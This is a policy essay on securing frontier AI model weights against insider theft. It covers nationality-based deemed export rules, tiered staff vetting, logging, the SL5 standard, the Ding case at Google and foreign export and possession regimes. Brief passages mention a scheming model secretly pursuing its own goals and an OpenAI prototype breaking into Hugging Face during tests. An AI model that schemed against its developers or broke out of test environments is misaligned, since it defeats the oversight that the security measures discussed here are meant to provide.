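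The best argument for considering nationality is that a foreign government could coerce even a loyal employee. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges citizens and organisations to help the state's intelligence work. An engineer who has no wish to steal anything may still give in if officials visit his parents. This is a real danger when a model's weights fit on a few hard drives.

The risk that a foreign government will pressure an employee depends on where the employee's family lives and what that government can do to them, and citizenship is only a rough guide to either. A naturalised American with parents in Shanghai may be easier to pressure than a Chinese citizen whose whole family lives in California. The deemed export rule covers only the Chinese citizen, and because BIS asks about family ties only in the licence application, it never asks the American about his. Some other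 tests address the risk more directly, such as the ITAR's screening for contacts with restricted countries and Japan's test of whether a foreign government has influence over a person.

People, including citizens, also leak secrets for money, out of conviction or through carelessness. Citizens were involved in most of the violations known to the Deemed Export Advisory Committee, which shows how much a rule limited to foreigners would miss. It doesn't show that citizens are more dangerous, since they make up most of the workforce.

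A developer can reasonably ask more questions about someone because of their nationality, but nationality is a poor basis for deciding who gets the weights. If Larkmoor barred its Chinese engineer but let his American colleagues copy the model without any record, it would block one possible thief while making theft easier for all the others.

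## Running a control plan inside an AI lab

A lab can make theft harder by limiting what each employee can access, whatever their nationality, and recording what they do with it. Companies that handle export-controlled technology put such rules in a technology control plan. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, an article written after the June order, argues that every frontier lab should have one if its foreign staff might come across controlled information.

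A company applying for a deemed export licence must send its control plan to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). A company that needs no licence can usually decide whether to write a plan, so a plan for Larkmoor's weights would be largely voluntary.

### Six elements in a chip factory

BIS looks for management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation in a control plan. One example in its guidelines is a foreign employee who helps develop electronic components and oversees their production line. The components, the machines and the technology behind them all have control numbers.

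The chip maker shows management commitment by putting a named official in charge of the plan. That official needs enough authority to refuse a factory manager's request to move the engineer to a different production line. Physical security means locked doors, escorts for visitors and screens that people can't read from the corridor. For information security, the company keeps its manufacturing recipes in restricted folders and logs who opens each file.

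The company starts screening by checking people's immigration status, to see whose access would count as an export, and searching government lists of barred people. Training has to include a foreign engineer's American colleagues, because one of them could release controlled technology by explaining it in conversation. In its self-evaluation, the company compares records of door and file access with its list of authorised people, and removes from the list anyone who has changed jobs.

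A defence contractor may have less freedom. An older policy of the Defense Security Service, which supervised contractors' security for the Pentagon, required contractors with certain foreign-ownership agreements to get the agency's approval for their plans. Each plan had to "reasonably foreclose the possibility" that foreign employees or visitors would get unauthorised access. The State Department's weapons rules, the ITAR, leave more to the company. They largely do not specify the exact security measures a plan needs, according to *Technology Control Plans Best Practices*.

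### What Larkmoor has to protect

Larkmoor's plan should begin with a list of what it protects. The list should include the weights of every version of the model, including old snapshots and the helpful-only version. It should also include the training code, notes on research methods, the results of dangerous tests, and the passwords and keys that give access to any of these.

The weights are the easiest item to secure because they are files that can stay on a few guarded servers. RAND points out that insights about training methods are harder to guard because they can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. Larkmoor can't log every conversation, but it can limit how many people learn each method.

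Larkmoor should record separately whether each item is export-controlled and whether it is dangerous. If its computer-design code has a control number, some foreign colleagues need a licence to see it. The weights have no control number, but they are dangerous whoever has them, so the company should restrict citizens' access to them too.

### Three tiers of staff

Just Security recommends matching the depth of vetting to the harm a person could do with their access. Larkmoor could apply this with three tiers.

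| Tier | Access | Screening | Approval | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Prompting the model with its safeguards on | Immigration status and government lists | Team manager | Prompts and answers, with automated alerts |
| Testers | Prompting the helpful-only version; biology and hacking tests | The same, plus a review of foreign contacts | Head of testing and export official, for each set of tests | Prompts, answers and the purpose of the test, with human review |
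| Custodians | Moving weights; removing safeguards | The same, plus a detailed questionnaire, interviews and continuing checks | Two people for each operation | Every command and copy, with both names |

Just Security is stricter about ordinary users and would review the foreign contacts of everyone who queries an unreleased model. At a lab like Larkmoor, that could mean most of the technical staff. Larkmoor's lighter check is defensible only if the safeguards keep dangerous answers from ordinary users. If testers found an easy way around the safeguards, the company would have to move these users up a tier or suspend their access.

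Under this plan, the Indian researcher's manager could no longer single-handedly approve a copy of the weights. A custodian would make the copy, and a second person would have to agree to it. Often the researcher wouldn't need a copy, because he could send his experiment to the server where the weights are stored. The outside evaluator would join the testers for a few days, with an account that expires when the contract ends.

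Larkmoor's plan should give the automated agent no more access than the person who started it has. The plan should also never count the agent as the second person who approves an operation, because one employee could then supply both approvals.

### Why a lab records the answers

When a chip maker's log shows that an engineer opened a certain file, anyone who wants to know what he learned can open the same file. If Larkmoor's log showed only that the researcher used the model for three hours, it would reveal almost nothing about what he learned, since he could have asked about cooling fans or viruses. The model produced its answers only when he asked, and some of them could be controlled technology.

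For this reason, Just Security recommends that labs log what people type into a model and what comes back. The logs deter misuse, help the company find violations, and provide evidence for reporting them voluntarily. Larkmoor should also record which version of the model answered, because the same question may produce a different answer later, especially if the company has replaced the model.

If a model's answer contains controlled technology, so does the log that records it, and letting a foreign security analyst read that log may count as a deemed export. A thief who stole the testers' logs would also get a collection of the model's most harmful answers. Larkmoor should guard these logs as closely as the test results and give access only to people who could lawfully have run the test themselves.

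Logging also depends on keeping the weights in one place. An employee who copied them to a private computer could prompt the model without leaving a record.

### Contacts instead of passports

Section 126.18 of the ITAR offers an alternative to sorting people by nationality. Under this exemption, foreign companies that already have permission to hold American technical data can share it with their employees from other countries. As Just Security explains, the company can rely on a security clearance from the host government or screen the employee for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, including China. The screening covers regular travel to those countries, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, business or financial ties, and any other conduct that suggests the employee might pass the data on.

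Larkmoor's London subsidiary could use this exemption if it lawfully held ITAR data, but the San Francisco office could not. A foreign engineer in San Francisco who passed the same screening would still need any licence the law requires. Larkmoor could still use the screening questions to help choose its testers and custodians, and ask them of Americans as well.

Suppose a British engineer spends every summer in Shenzhen advising a robotics company, while a Chinese colleague hasn't been back to China for ten years. The deemed export rule may stop only the Chinese engineer, but someone reviewing their contacts would have more questions about the British one.

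The review can become a nationality test if the company applies it crudely. Almost everyone who grew up in China has continuing contact with Chinese nationals, such as their parents. A lab that rejected people for calling their families would exclude much the same group as a nationality test would, and could face a claim of national-origin discrimination. It should ask instead whether a particular contact has leverage over the employee or an interest in the technology. The review also relies on honest answers, which someone planning a theft is unlikely to give.

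Contact screening can't settle every case, because a lab can't always predict whether a model's answer will fall under the ITAR, and the State Department's policy is to deny ITAR licences for Chinese nationals. Just Security expects labs to keep some employees out of tests designed to draw out weapons-related answers, rather than bar them from the model altogether. This is a sensible compromise, although it would exclude some people from safety work they are well qualified to do.

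### Background checks and the government's offer

A private company has limited means of checking what its staff say about their money, travel and families. Most frontier labs have their headquarters in California. If an employer there uses an outside firm's investigative report on someone, the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act requires the employer to tell the person in writing what the inquiry covers, get written permission and let the person request a copy of the report.

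According to Just Security, Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these duties can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence. He argued that an employer should not have to share a counterintelligence assessment with the candidate. His argument is persuasive for candidates who are foreign agents, but most are not, and a candidate may need a copy of the assessment to show that the investigator confused them with somebody else.

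The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) offered labs another route on 5 June, a week before Lutnick's letter to Anthropic. It gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to form partnerships with "willing" companies to secure the most advanced AI. The help may include "assisting with personnel vetting", as well as intelligence about threats and joint security tests. The memorandum doesn't specify which employees the agencies would check or how, and it gives companies no enforceable right to this help.

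The government has investigative powers that a lab lacks. *The Personnel Vetting Process*, by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, describes how the government vets its workers and contractors. An applicant fills in a questionnaire, officials search financial and police databases, and an investigator may interview the applicant and people who know them. A trained official then weighs the evidence. Afterwards, automated checks continue to look for things such as foreign travel, suspicious payments and arrests. People can't start the process themselves; an agency or an approved contractor must sponsor them. The process is designed for people who work for the government or on its behalf, so a Larkmoor engineer with a purely commercial job would not obviously qualify.

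Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information to itself and give the lab only a recommendation about access. This could reduce the conflict with California's law, but an employee might lose important work over evidence that neither they nor their employer had seen. Walsh and colleagues note that people who fail government vetting may have a right to appeal, and lab staff should have one too. Just Security also proposes that Congress override the state's procedures for a narrow set of sensitive AI jobs.

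Some labs may not want the Pentagon to recommend who should work on their models. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the department over military uses of its models, so it had reason to be wary of such recommendations.

### What labs publish, and a stricter standard

Labs have publicly described some of their controls, such as Anthropic's separate system for Mythos Preview's weights. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists developers' broader commitments, such as internal and external oversight and tests that do not underestimate a model's abilities. A control plan has to be more specific, including who may copy the weights and who must agree to it.

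*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) gives much more detail. SL5, or Security Level 5, is protection meant to withstand the most capable foreign states. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, but this doesn't mean their companies have adopted the standard.

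Under the draft, the weights stay in isolated "Weight Enclaves", on a network with no outside connection. The last line of defence is a physical limit on how fast data can leave. At 10 kilobytes a second, for example, copying out a trillion weights stored at one byte each (a terabyte) would take more than three years, while a page of text would take less than a second. A lab with many users would need a higher limit, which would also let a thief copy the weights faster.

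The draft sorts staff into five levels. Only people at the highest level may enter the most secure areas without an escort, and two of them must be there at all times. Two people, at least one of them from the highest level, must approve any operation on the weights. A lab would also rescreen staff every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest, according to the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*.

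Thiergart and colleagues want labs to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029. They are unsure whether private vetting can ever be good enough against a foreign state, and think labs may need government help or new legal powers. Requiring two people for the most dangerous operations partly addresses this, because a spy who passes vetting still needs an accomplice or a careless colleague.

### The theft at Google

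Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, where his job gave him access to confidential information about its AI data centres. The Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* summarises the 2024 indictment, which alleges that he began uploading files to a personal account in May 2022 and continued for almost a year. He allegedly converted the material to another format first, so Google's leak-detection system didn't flag it. During that year he allegedly spent five months in China, where he met investors on behalf of a start-up. A colleague later allegedly scanned his badge at a Google office while Ding was in China again.

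In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* describes more than 2,000 pages about Google's chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that in August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. The theft counts, which require no link to a foreign government, stood.

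A US court sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He has appealed, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

The sentence came more than three years after the last upload. Trade-secret law can punish a thief and may deter the next one, but it can't make people forget what they have read. It also protects the owner's interests rather than the public's, so if Larkmoor's managers approved a reckless transfer of the weights, there would be no theft to punish. A control plan helps with a prosecution because the law protects only information that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret.

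A passport test would have flagged Ding, who is a Chinese national, along with every other Chinese citizen at Google. A review of contacts would have covered more telling facts, such as his long stay in China and his role at the start-up, but he was hiding that role. Periodic screening might have come too late, because the uploads lasted just under a year and even the 13-month cycle in the SL5 draft could have missed them all.

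Google might have had a better chance of stopping Ding if it had blocked uploads from work computers to personal accounts, whatever the file format. Comparing badge scans with the places where staff logged in might have exposed the badge trick. According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", which suggests that fairly simple controls might have worked. But Google already had leak detection, badges and a code of conduct that Ding had signed. A useful self-evaluation would test such controls as well as check that they exist, for example by having a trusted employee try to get a harmless file out.

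### Slower research, less privacy, and permitted use

Strict plans slow research down. Researchers studying a model's internals often run code, look at the result and change the code a minute later. The SL5 draft forbids this kind of interactive coding inside the Weight Enclaves, where all code needs testing and a digital signature before it runs. The draft's limits on moving data could also make it impractical to train one model across several distant data centres. A lab that adopted the whole standard could fall behind competitors that did not, so Larkmoor would probably do better to start with the custodians and the helpful-only version.

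The loss of privacy is harder to limit, because every user's prompts go into the logs. Employees may ask a model about an illness, a quarrel with a manager or how to report a safety problem to the government. The general security guidance on which the SL5 draft builds recommends using personnel records to spot insider threats, since some insiders show signs of discontent before they act. It also warns that this could raise serious privacy concerns and advises involving lawyers. Larkmoor could have software search the logs for dangerous material and require two people's approval before anyone reads a named employee's prompts. It should also bar managers from searching the logs for critics.

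Even a plan that everyone obeys mainly controls who has access. Apollo Research warns that a company might unknowingly use a scheming model, one that secretly pursues its own goals, to automate AI research. Vetting staff wouldn't prevent that. Thiergart and colleagues count such models as insider threats, but their first draft has no measures specific to them. The break-in at Hugging Face resulted from OpenAI's own tests, so stricter rules on who could log in would probably not have prevented it.

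Larkmoor's chief executive could order two vetted custodians to remove the model's safeguards and have it design its successor. Both custodians would sign the approval and the logs would record every prompt, so an auditor could read all of it without finding a breach of the plan.

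## How China, Japan, Britain and the EU treat sharing inside the country

Few other governments have anything quite like the US deemed export rule. Suppose four local companies in Shanghai, Osaka, Manchester and Munich each train an unreleased model like Larkmoor's. At each company, an Indian researcher who lives and works nearby copies the weights from one local machine to another, and a colleague in Canada logs in to prompt the model.

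### China's export control law

Article 2 of China's Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, applies when somebody moves a controlled item out of China or when a Chinese citizen, company or other organisation provides one to a foreign organisation or individual. It doesn't specify where the second kind of transfer has to happen, so on its face it covers a Chinese engineer in China who explains controlled technology to an Indian colleague at the next desk.

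The commerce ministry was more explicit about rare-earth technology in October 2025, when its Announcement No. 62 defined exporting to include providing the technology to foreign organisations and individuals within China. It listed teaching, joint research and employment among the ways of doing so. The ministry suspended the announcement a month later, but the text is good evidence that Chinese officials are willing to write something close to a deemed export rule.

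The Shanghai lab still wouldn't need a permit for everything it showed its Indian researcher. The law covers items on China's control lists, plus unlisted items if the exporter knows, or the authorities tell it, that they could endanger national security or help with terrorism or weapons of mass destruction. The lists don't appear to include AI model weights, so the researcher could probably copy them without a permit unless the lab knew of such a danger or officials had warned it of one.

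### The October 2026 draft

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), and its science ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. They relied on the Foreign Trade Law and the technology import and export regulations instead of the Export Control Law. Those regulations define a technology export as a transfer from inside China to outside it.

The ministries want to add the technologies to an existing catalogue. Companies may not export technologies that the catalogue prohibits, and they need a licence to export those it restricts. They can export other technologies freely but must register the contract, as Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* explains.

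荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article from the magazine 南风窗, sets out the thresholds. The draft restricts the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three tests:

1. Its developer used 10^26 or more operations, the same figure as in the abandoned US entry 4E091.
2. It has at least 2 trillion parameters, which are roughly the same thing as weights.
3. It ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.

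The restriction must include the weights, because the commerce ministry counts installing a restricted model on computers abroad as an export, and installing a model requires sending its weights. Training code and know-how could also qualify as core technology, since the regulations behind the draft list technical secrets and technical services among the things a company can export. A checkpoint, or saved snapshot of the model, might qualify very early in training. Developers fix the number of parameters before training starts, so the first checkpoint of a 2-trillion-parameter model already exceeds the size threshold, even if it can barely write a sentence.

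According to 荣, Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. The draft excludes technology that is already public, such as through open-source release or academic papers. This exclusion covers the published versions of Kimi and Qwen but not ERNIE 5.0, which is closed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and ranks in the top ten, but its developer has published the weights.

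The ranking test works poorly for unreleased models. A model that nobody outside the company has used won't appear in a public ranking, and its position could change whenever a competitor released something better. The ministry expects exporters to judge for themselves whether the rules cover their technology. The Shanghai lab would therefore have to compare its secret model with competitors' public ones, and officials would struggle to check the result.

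Regardless of a model's size, the draft would prohibit its export if it was trained on "core data" and restrict its export if it was trained on "important data", two categories of nationally sensitive data. Both entries describe models that provide services after training, so a model its developer never offered to anyone might fall outside them.

The draft would also prohibit exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict exports of technology that uses AI to find software vulnerabilities. Unlike 4E091, these two entries could cover small specialised models. Other entries would restrict technology for AI agents that can split a task into 20 or more steps, work in groups of 60 or more, or choose among at least 200 outside tools, if the agents also meet set accuracy or success rates. The draft would ban exports outright for high-performing agents built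 mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work.

### Logging in from abroad, copying in Shanghai

A commerce ministry spokesperson said the central test was whether restricted technology moves out of China (state broadcaster's transcript, 央视新闻, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026). The spokesperson said a company would need no large-model export licence to let people abroad use a restricted model through an API, app, website or online software service, or to put a lightweight version on their devices. It would need one to install the restricted model itself on computers abroad, although an automatic licence might be available if the computers were in the company's own cloud.

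These examples concern services for outsiders, but by the same reasoning the Canadian colleague can probably prompt the Shanghai lab's model. If her login also let her download the weights, the lab would be exporting them. An answer could still fall under another entry, for instance if it contained a new technique for mutating malicious code. But the ministry's position on ordinary access is almost the opposite of Lutnick's June order.

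The October draft lists AI models, but it doesn't appear to cover the Indian researcher's copy of the weights in Shanghai, because he moves nothing out of China. He would need to consider the draft if he took the copy to Bangalore. China's Export Control Law can apply to foreign staff inside the country, but it doesn't seem to list AI models, so neither appears to control sharing a model with foreign staff inside China.

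The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. The ministries do not appear to have issued a final version by early December.

### Registration before export

One part of the October announcement took effect immediately. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, anyone exporting a technology on the draft list must first register with the commerce ministry, even if the export had already begun. 商务部 requires registration in four situations:

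1. Somebody transfers ownership of the technology abroad.
2. Somebody licenses technology in China for use abroad.
3. The technology's owner or actual controller becomes an entity outside China.
4. The ministry specifically requires registration, by notice or similar means.

The exporter has to name the recipient and destination, describe the technology and its use, and estimate the price. The announcement doesn't require the exporter to wait for approval. 玉渊谭天's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary from an account affiliated with the state broadcaster, reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax have both registered, then published models and licensed them abroad. The account has an interest in reassuring the industry, but two completed cases within a week suggest that the duty is fairly light.

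The rule about a change of owner or controller could apply even if no files move. If a foreign company bought the Shanghai lab today and the lab's model met a threshold, the lab would have to register. 荣 connects the new policy with Manus, an AI agent company that moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025. Meta agreed to buy Manus that December for $2 billion to $2.5 billion, and the Chinese government prohibited the deal in April 2026.

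The ministry can add cases by notice, somewhat as BIS can send is-informed letters, but the announcement describes these cases as exports. To make the Shanghai lab register its Indian researcher, the ministry would have to explain how giving him a local copy counts as a transfer out of China.

### Japan's test of influence

Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act requires permission to provide listed technology abroad or to a non-resident in Japan. A foreigner who takes a job at an office in Japan generally counts as a resident straight away, and other foreigners become residents after six months in the country. Before 2022, the Osaka lab could therefore have shared listed technology with its Indian researcher without permission on his first day at work, even if a foreign government had been paying him.

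The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) changed this by revising its official interpretation of the act from 1 May 2022. Companies and universities must now treat a resident like a non-resident if the person falls into one of three categories:

1. The person has a contract with a foreign government, company, university or other organisation, and has to follow its instructions or owes it a duty of care.
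2. The person receives, or has a promise of, large financial benefits from a foreign government, such as a quarter or more of their annual income.
3. The person acts in Japan on a foreign government's instructions.

The contract category excludes researchers who also work for a foreign company in the same corporate group as their Japanese employer, and those who agree that the Japanese employer's instructions take priority.

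METI's test doesn't depend on nationality, so if the Indian researcher has no such ties, the Osaka lab can treat him like any other resident. A Japanese colleague with a second job at a foreign university might need permission to see the same listed technology. But the test misses an engineer whom a foreign government could pressure through his family. Until officials give him instructions, he may have no contract, payment or order that puts him in any category.

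Enforcement relies heavily on what people tell their employers. New staff normally sign a declaration, and for existing staff METI accepts workplace rules that require them to report outside work. METI can also tell an employer that someone falls into a category, which is probably the only way the employer would learn that the person had lied.

This matters little for weights at present, because Japan's control list doesn't appear to include them. Even a researcher under strong foreign influence could copy the weights without permission unless Japan's additional rules on technology for weapons applied. The Canadian colleague is outside Japan, so the lab would need permission to send her listed technology. If she only prompts the model, the lab has to consider what the answers contain.

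### Britain and the EU

Britain's main export rules apply when technology leaves the country. Emailing a controlled file abroad can be an export, and so can reading it over the phone to somebody overseas or giving them access to it on a British server. Showing the file to a foreign colleague in Manchester doesn't count as an export. Researchers from many foreign countries do need security clearance before working in some sensitive fields, mainly at universities, but this scheme is part of the visa system and doesn't require a new permit each time somebody shares a file.

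The narrower rules on weapons of mass destruction can apply to sharing inside Britain. Under the Export Control Order 2008, a person needs a licence to pass technology by any means to someone else in Britain if they know, or the government has told them, that it may be for such weapons outside the country. The technology doesn't have to be on a control list. If the Manchester lab learned that a researcher wanted its biology model for a foreign weapons programme, it would need a licence to give him the weights, even if he were British. Without such knowledge or a government warning, it could let the Indian researcher copy them.

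The EU's Dual-Use Regulation of 2021 also mainly controls what crosses a border, in this case the EU's external border. Most listed technology can move freely between member states, so a lab in Munich could usually send it to a colleague in Lyon without a licence. Making listed software or technology available electronically to someone outside the EU counts as an export. If the lab's model weights were listed and a colleague in Canada could download them, the lab would need authorisation, although a standing EU authorisation covers most exports to Canada. It is less clear whether letting her prompt the model would count as making it available, since she would receive only its answers.

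The regulation has a separate rule on technical assistance, which includes training, advice and passing on working knowledge. The rule can apply inside the EU when the person receiving help lives outside the EU and is visiting. It covers only assistance related to a listed item, and the provider needs authorisation if the authorities say the item may be for weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. A provider who knows of such a use must tell the authorities.

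This rule could cover an outside evaluator from Singapore who spends a few days at the Munich lab, but not the Indian researcher, who lives in Munich. It also has little effect on weights themselves, because neither the EU nor Britain appears to have put general-purpose model weights on its control list.

### What decides each case

| Rule | Nationality | Influence | Location | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
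| China's Export Control Law | Yes, if the recipient is foreign | No | Yes | Yes, for unlisted items |
| China's October draft | No | No | Yes, with a separate trigger for foreign control | For some agents |
| Japan | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, for unlisted technology |
| Britain's export rules | No | No | Yes | Yes, even inside the country for weapons of mass destruction |
| EU Dual-Use Regulation | No | No | Yes, including where a visitor lives | Yes, including for technical assistance |

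Some of these rules can apply to citizens of the lab's own country. Japan's can cover a Japanese engineer paid by a foreign government, and Britain's can cover a British citizen who gives technology to another for a foreign weapons programme. But both apply only when someone provides technology to someone else and there is a foreign connection.

None of them requires permission when citizens without such ties run their company's model on the company's own computers. 玉渊谭天 describes the Chinese policy as managing the export of technology, not the technology itself. Under the October announcement, the Shanghai lab's Chinese staff could use a model with 5 trillion parameters to design its successor without registering anything.

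## Permits to possess: pathogens, nuclear material and weapons manufacture

Export rules don't apply to Larkmoor's citizen engineer because she passes nothing abroad or to a foreign colleague. If the company kept anthrax bacteria instead of a model, she would need the federal government's approval before she could have access to them, and Larkmoor would need a certificate before it could possess any. US law requires a possession permit, meaning a licence or registration needed merely to hold or make something, for dangerous pathogens and for the materials at the core of nuclear weapons. Weapons makers need only register with the State Department, but they must do so even if they never export anything.

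### Registering a laboratory

The Federal Select Agent Program regulates pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten public health or farming. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Agriculture Department jointly run it. Their list of "select agents" includes ricin, Ebola virus and the organisms that cause anthrax and smallpox. With some exemptions, the *Select Agents and Toxins* part of the Code of Federal Regulations bars anyone from possessing, using or transferring a listed agent without a certificate of registration. The list also covers genetic material that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus. Some toxins are regulated only when one lead researcher controls more than a set amount, such as 1 milligram of botulinum toxin or 1,000 milligrams of ricin.

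A lab that applies must name a Responsible Official, who must have the authority to enforce the rules and be physically present at the site. The FBI runs checks on this official and, for a private lab, on the organisation and the people who own or control it. The agencies can inspect the building and ask for the lab's security, biosafety and emergency plans before they decide. A certificate lasts at most three years and covers one physical location and specific agents and activities.

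The lab needs approval before it adds an agent or starts a new kind of work. US export law has no such rule for changes of use within the country. A few experiments also need separate permission. For example, a lab may not make a listed pathogen resistant to a drug without approval if that could make the disease harder to control. A lab may not keep the product of an unapproved experiment either.

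### Who may have a key

A person has access to a select agent if they possess it or have "the ability to gain possession" of it. A technician who can unlock a freezer of anthrax needs approval even if she never opens it. Under US export controls, by contrast, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) doesn't treat potential access to technology as a release.

The FBI's check is an electronic search of records for "restricted persons", whom the *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* title of the U.S. Code bars from possessing select agents. They include people convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, fugitives, unlawful users of controlled drugs and foreigners who are in the country illegally. The law bars people because of their nationality only if they are citizens of a country that the State Department has designated as a sponsor of terrorism and do not have a green card.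 Larkmoor's Indian researcher could therefore pass the check, though an American colleague with a fraud conviction might fail it.

For the most dangerous agents, called Tier 1, the lab must also assess each person's suitability itself and keep monitoring it, partly through reports from colleagues. The lab needs at least three physical barriers. Guards or police must be able to arrive within 15 minutes, or the barriers must be strong enough to delay an intruder until they arrive. People who work unescorted with smallpox virus need a Top Secret clearance. A separate law bans everyone from possessing that virus except under the authority of the Secretary of Health and Human Services, and sets a minimum sentence of 25 years.

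### Vials, inspectors and reports

For each pathogen in long-term storage, the lab records where it is, who took it out and what they used it for. It also keeps a running total of each toxin by weight or volume. The rules don't require a running total of living organisms, which would mean little because they multiply. Every transfer to another organisation needs advance authorisation, and the recipient must normally be registered.

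Inspectors can arrive unannounced and copy records. The lab must immediately report any theft, loss or "release", which here means an escape from containment or a worker's exposure. A person who knowingly possesses a select agent without registration faces up to five years in prison, and a restricted person faces up to ten. The agencies can also suspend or revoke a lab's certificate, and the lab must then immediately stop all use of the agent and secure it.

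At the end of 2024, 230 organisations held registrations and 8,902 people had approved access, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's latest annual report. The programme granted 4,210 approvals that year, including renewals, and barred 18 people. It carried out 196 inspections. Labs reported no thefts, nine losses and 273 releases, none of which made anyone ill. One loss was later found and the other eight were record-keeping problems, according to a programme summary. The agencies referred 14 matters to the FBI but did not suspend or revoke any registrations. These totals may since have fallen, because the three bacteria that topped the CDC's list of most-registered agents are no longer regulated.

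The programme also says that since it began in 2003, work with select agents in regulated labs has killed no laboratory worker and caused no reported illness among the public. That is a good record, but the claim comes from the regulator and depends on labs noticing their own accidents. The 273 release reports are more encouraging than they look. Labs probably report so many small accidents because they expect help fixing them more than they fear losing their certificates. A regulator of AI labs would need the same candour from the labs it oversees.

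### Weighing plutonium

The Atomic Energy Act forbids possessing plutonium or enriched uranium without authority, which for a private company normally means a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The applicant describes the site, the material, the amount and the intended use, and explains how it will guard and account for the material. The licence sets the maximum amount the holder may possess. Anyone who wilfully possesses such material without a licence can go to prison for up to ten years, or for life if they meant to harm the United States.

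The NRC sets stricter requirements for sites that have more nuclear material or material that is easier to make into a bomb. Category I, the strictest, covers sites with at least 5 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or at least 2 kilograms of plutonium. These sites need armed guards, several layers of barriers, and searches of people leaving the areas where staff handle the material. Employees who could steal it need a government background investigation, whose depth depends on their job. The NRC reports on security inspections at these sites and at nuclear power plants. Its tests include mock attacks by a trained team.

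The plant also has to show that nothing is missing. At least every six months, a Category I fuel plant measures its stock and calculates a difference:

Inventory difference = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − measured closing stock

Suppose a plant starts with 100 kilograms of nuclear material, receives 20 and ships 15. It should then have 105. If it measures 104.9, the 0.1-kilogram difference could come from measurement error, residue in the pipes or theft. The plant estimates its instruments' error in advance and has to investigate any larger gap. The method works because a thief who takes a kilogram leaves the plant with a kilogram less.

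### A register of weapons makers

Anyone in the business of making items that the US State Department controls as weapons must register with the department, even if they make only one item once. This includes a company that makes a missile part for the US Army and never exports anything. According to the *Registration of Manufacturers and Exporters* part of the Code of Federal Regulations, registration is "primarily a means to provide the U.S. Government with necessary information" about who makes and exports weapons. Registration doesn't give a company any right to export.

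A senior officer signs the application. The *Registration* section of the Code of Federal Regulations requires the company to disclose whether its directors or senior officers have faced charges under certain criminal laws and, if its owners are foreign, who ultimately owns it. The company must renew its registration every year, report a change of address, ownership or directors within five days, and give 60 days' notice before selling control to a foreign buyer. It must also keep records of what it makes and where those items go, which officials can inspect at any time. Under the *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* title of the U.S. Code, a wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

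Registration is cheap to run because officials don't test the missile part or decide whether the company should make it. About 14,500 companies and other organisations were on the register in the 2023 fiscal year, according to the State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2024), a rule that raised the fees. A maker that doesn't export pays $3,000 a year. The government can use the register to see whom to visit and which foreign purchases to examine. It isn't an exact list of weapons makers, because some large companies, as the State Department acknowledges, insist that their suppliers register even if the law doesn't require it.

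The rules also exempt people who make things "solely for experimental or scientific purposes, including research and development". This is reasonable for a physical prototype that can do little until somebody builds more copies. If Congress copied the exemption into a law on AI, almost every developer could claim it for an unreleased model. OpenAI, for example, could claim it for the research prototype that broke into Hugging Face.

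### What Larkmoor would register, and whom it would clear

None of these permits covers Larkmoor's model today. The table shows what each duty could become if a law applied it to the company.

| Duty | Existing example | Equivalent at Larkmoor | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register | A lab's certificate, a weapons maker's yearly statement | The company, its computing sites and its most capable models | Training records and computing bills against the declared models |
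| Clear people | FBI check before access to a pathogen | Everyone who can copy the weights or remove safeguards | Account permissions against the list of approved people |
| Count | Kilograms of plutonium, vials in a freezer | The systems allowed to store weights, and the versions on each | Files on those systems, and logs of copying |
| Approve new work | A new activity on a lab's certificate | A new use, such as automated AI research | Records of what the model has been running |
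| Report incidents | Theft, loss or escape of a pathogen | Weights outside the approved systems, or a model that gets out of a test environment | Security alerts against the reports filed |

Under such a permit, the citizen engineer and the Indian researcher would need the same approval to copy the weights. The manager could no longer authorise the researcher's copy unless the certificate also listed the second machine. If the automated agent could reach the weights, Larkmoor would have to name an approved person responsible for it, because the FBI can't run a criminal record check on software.

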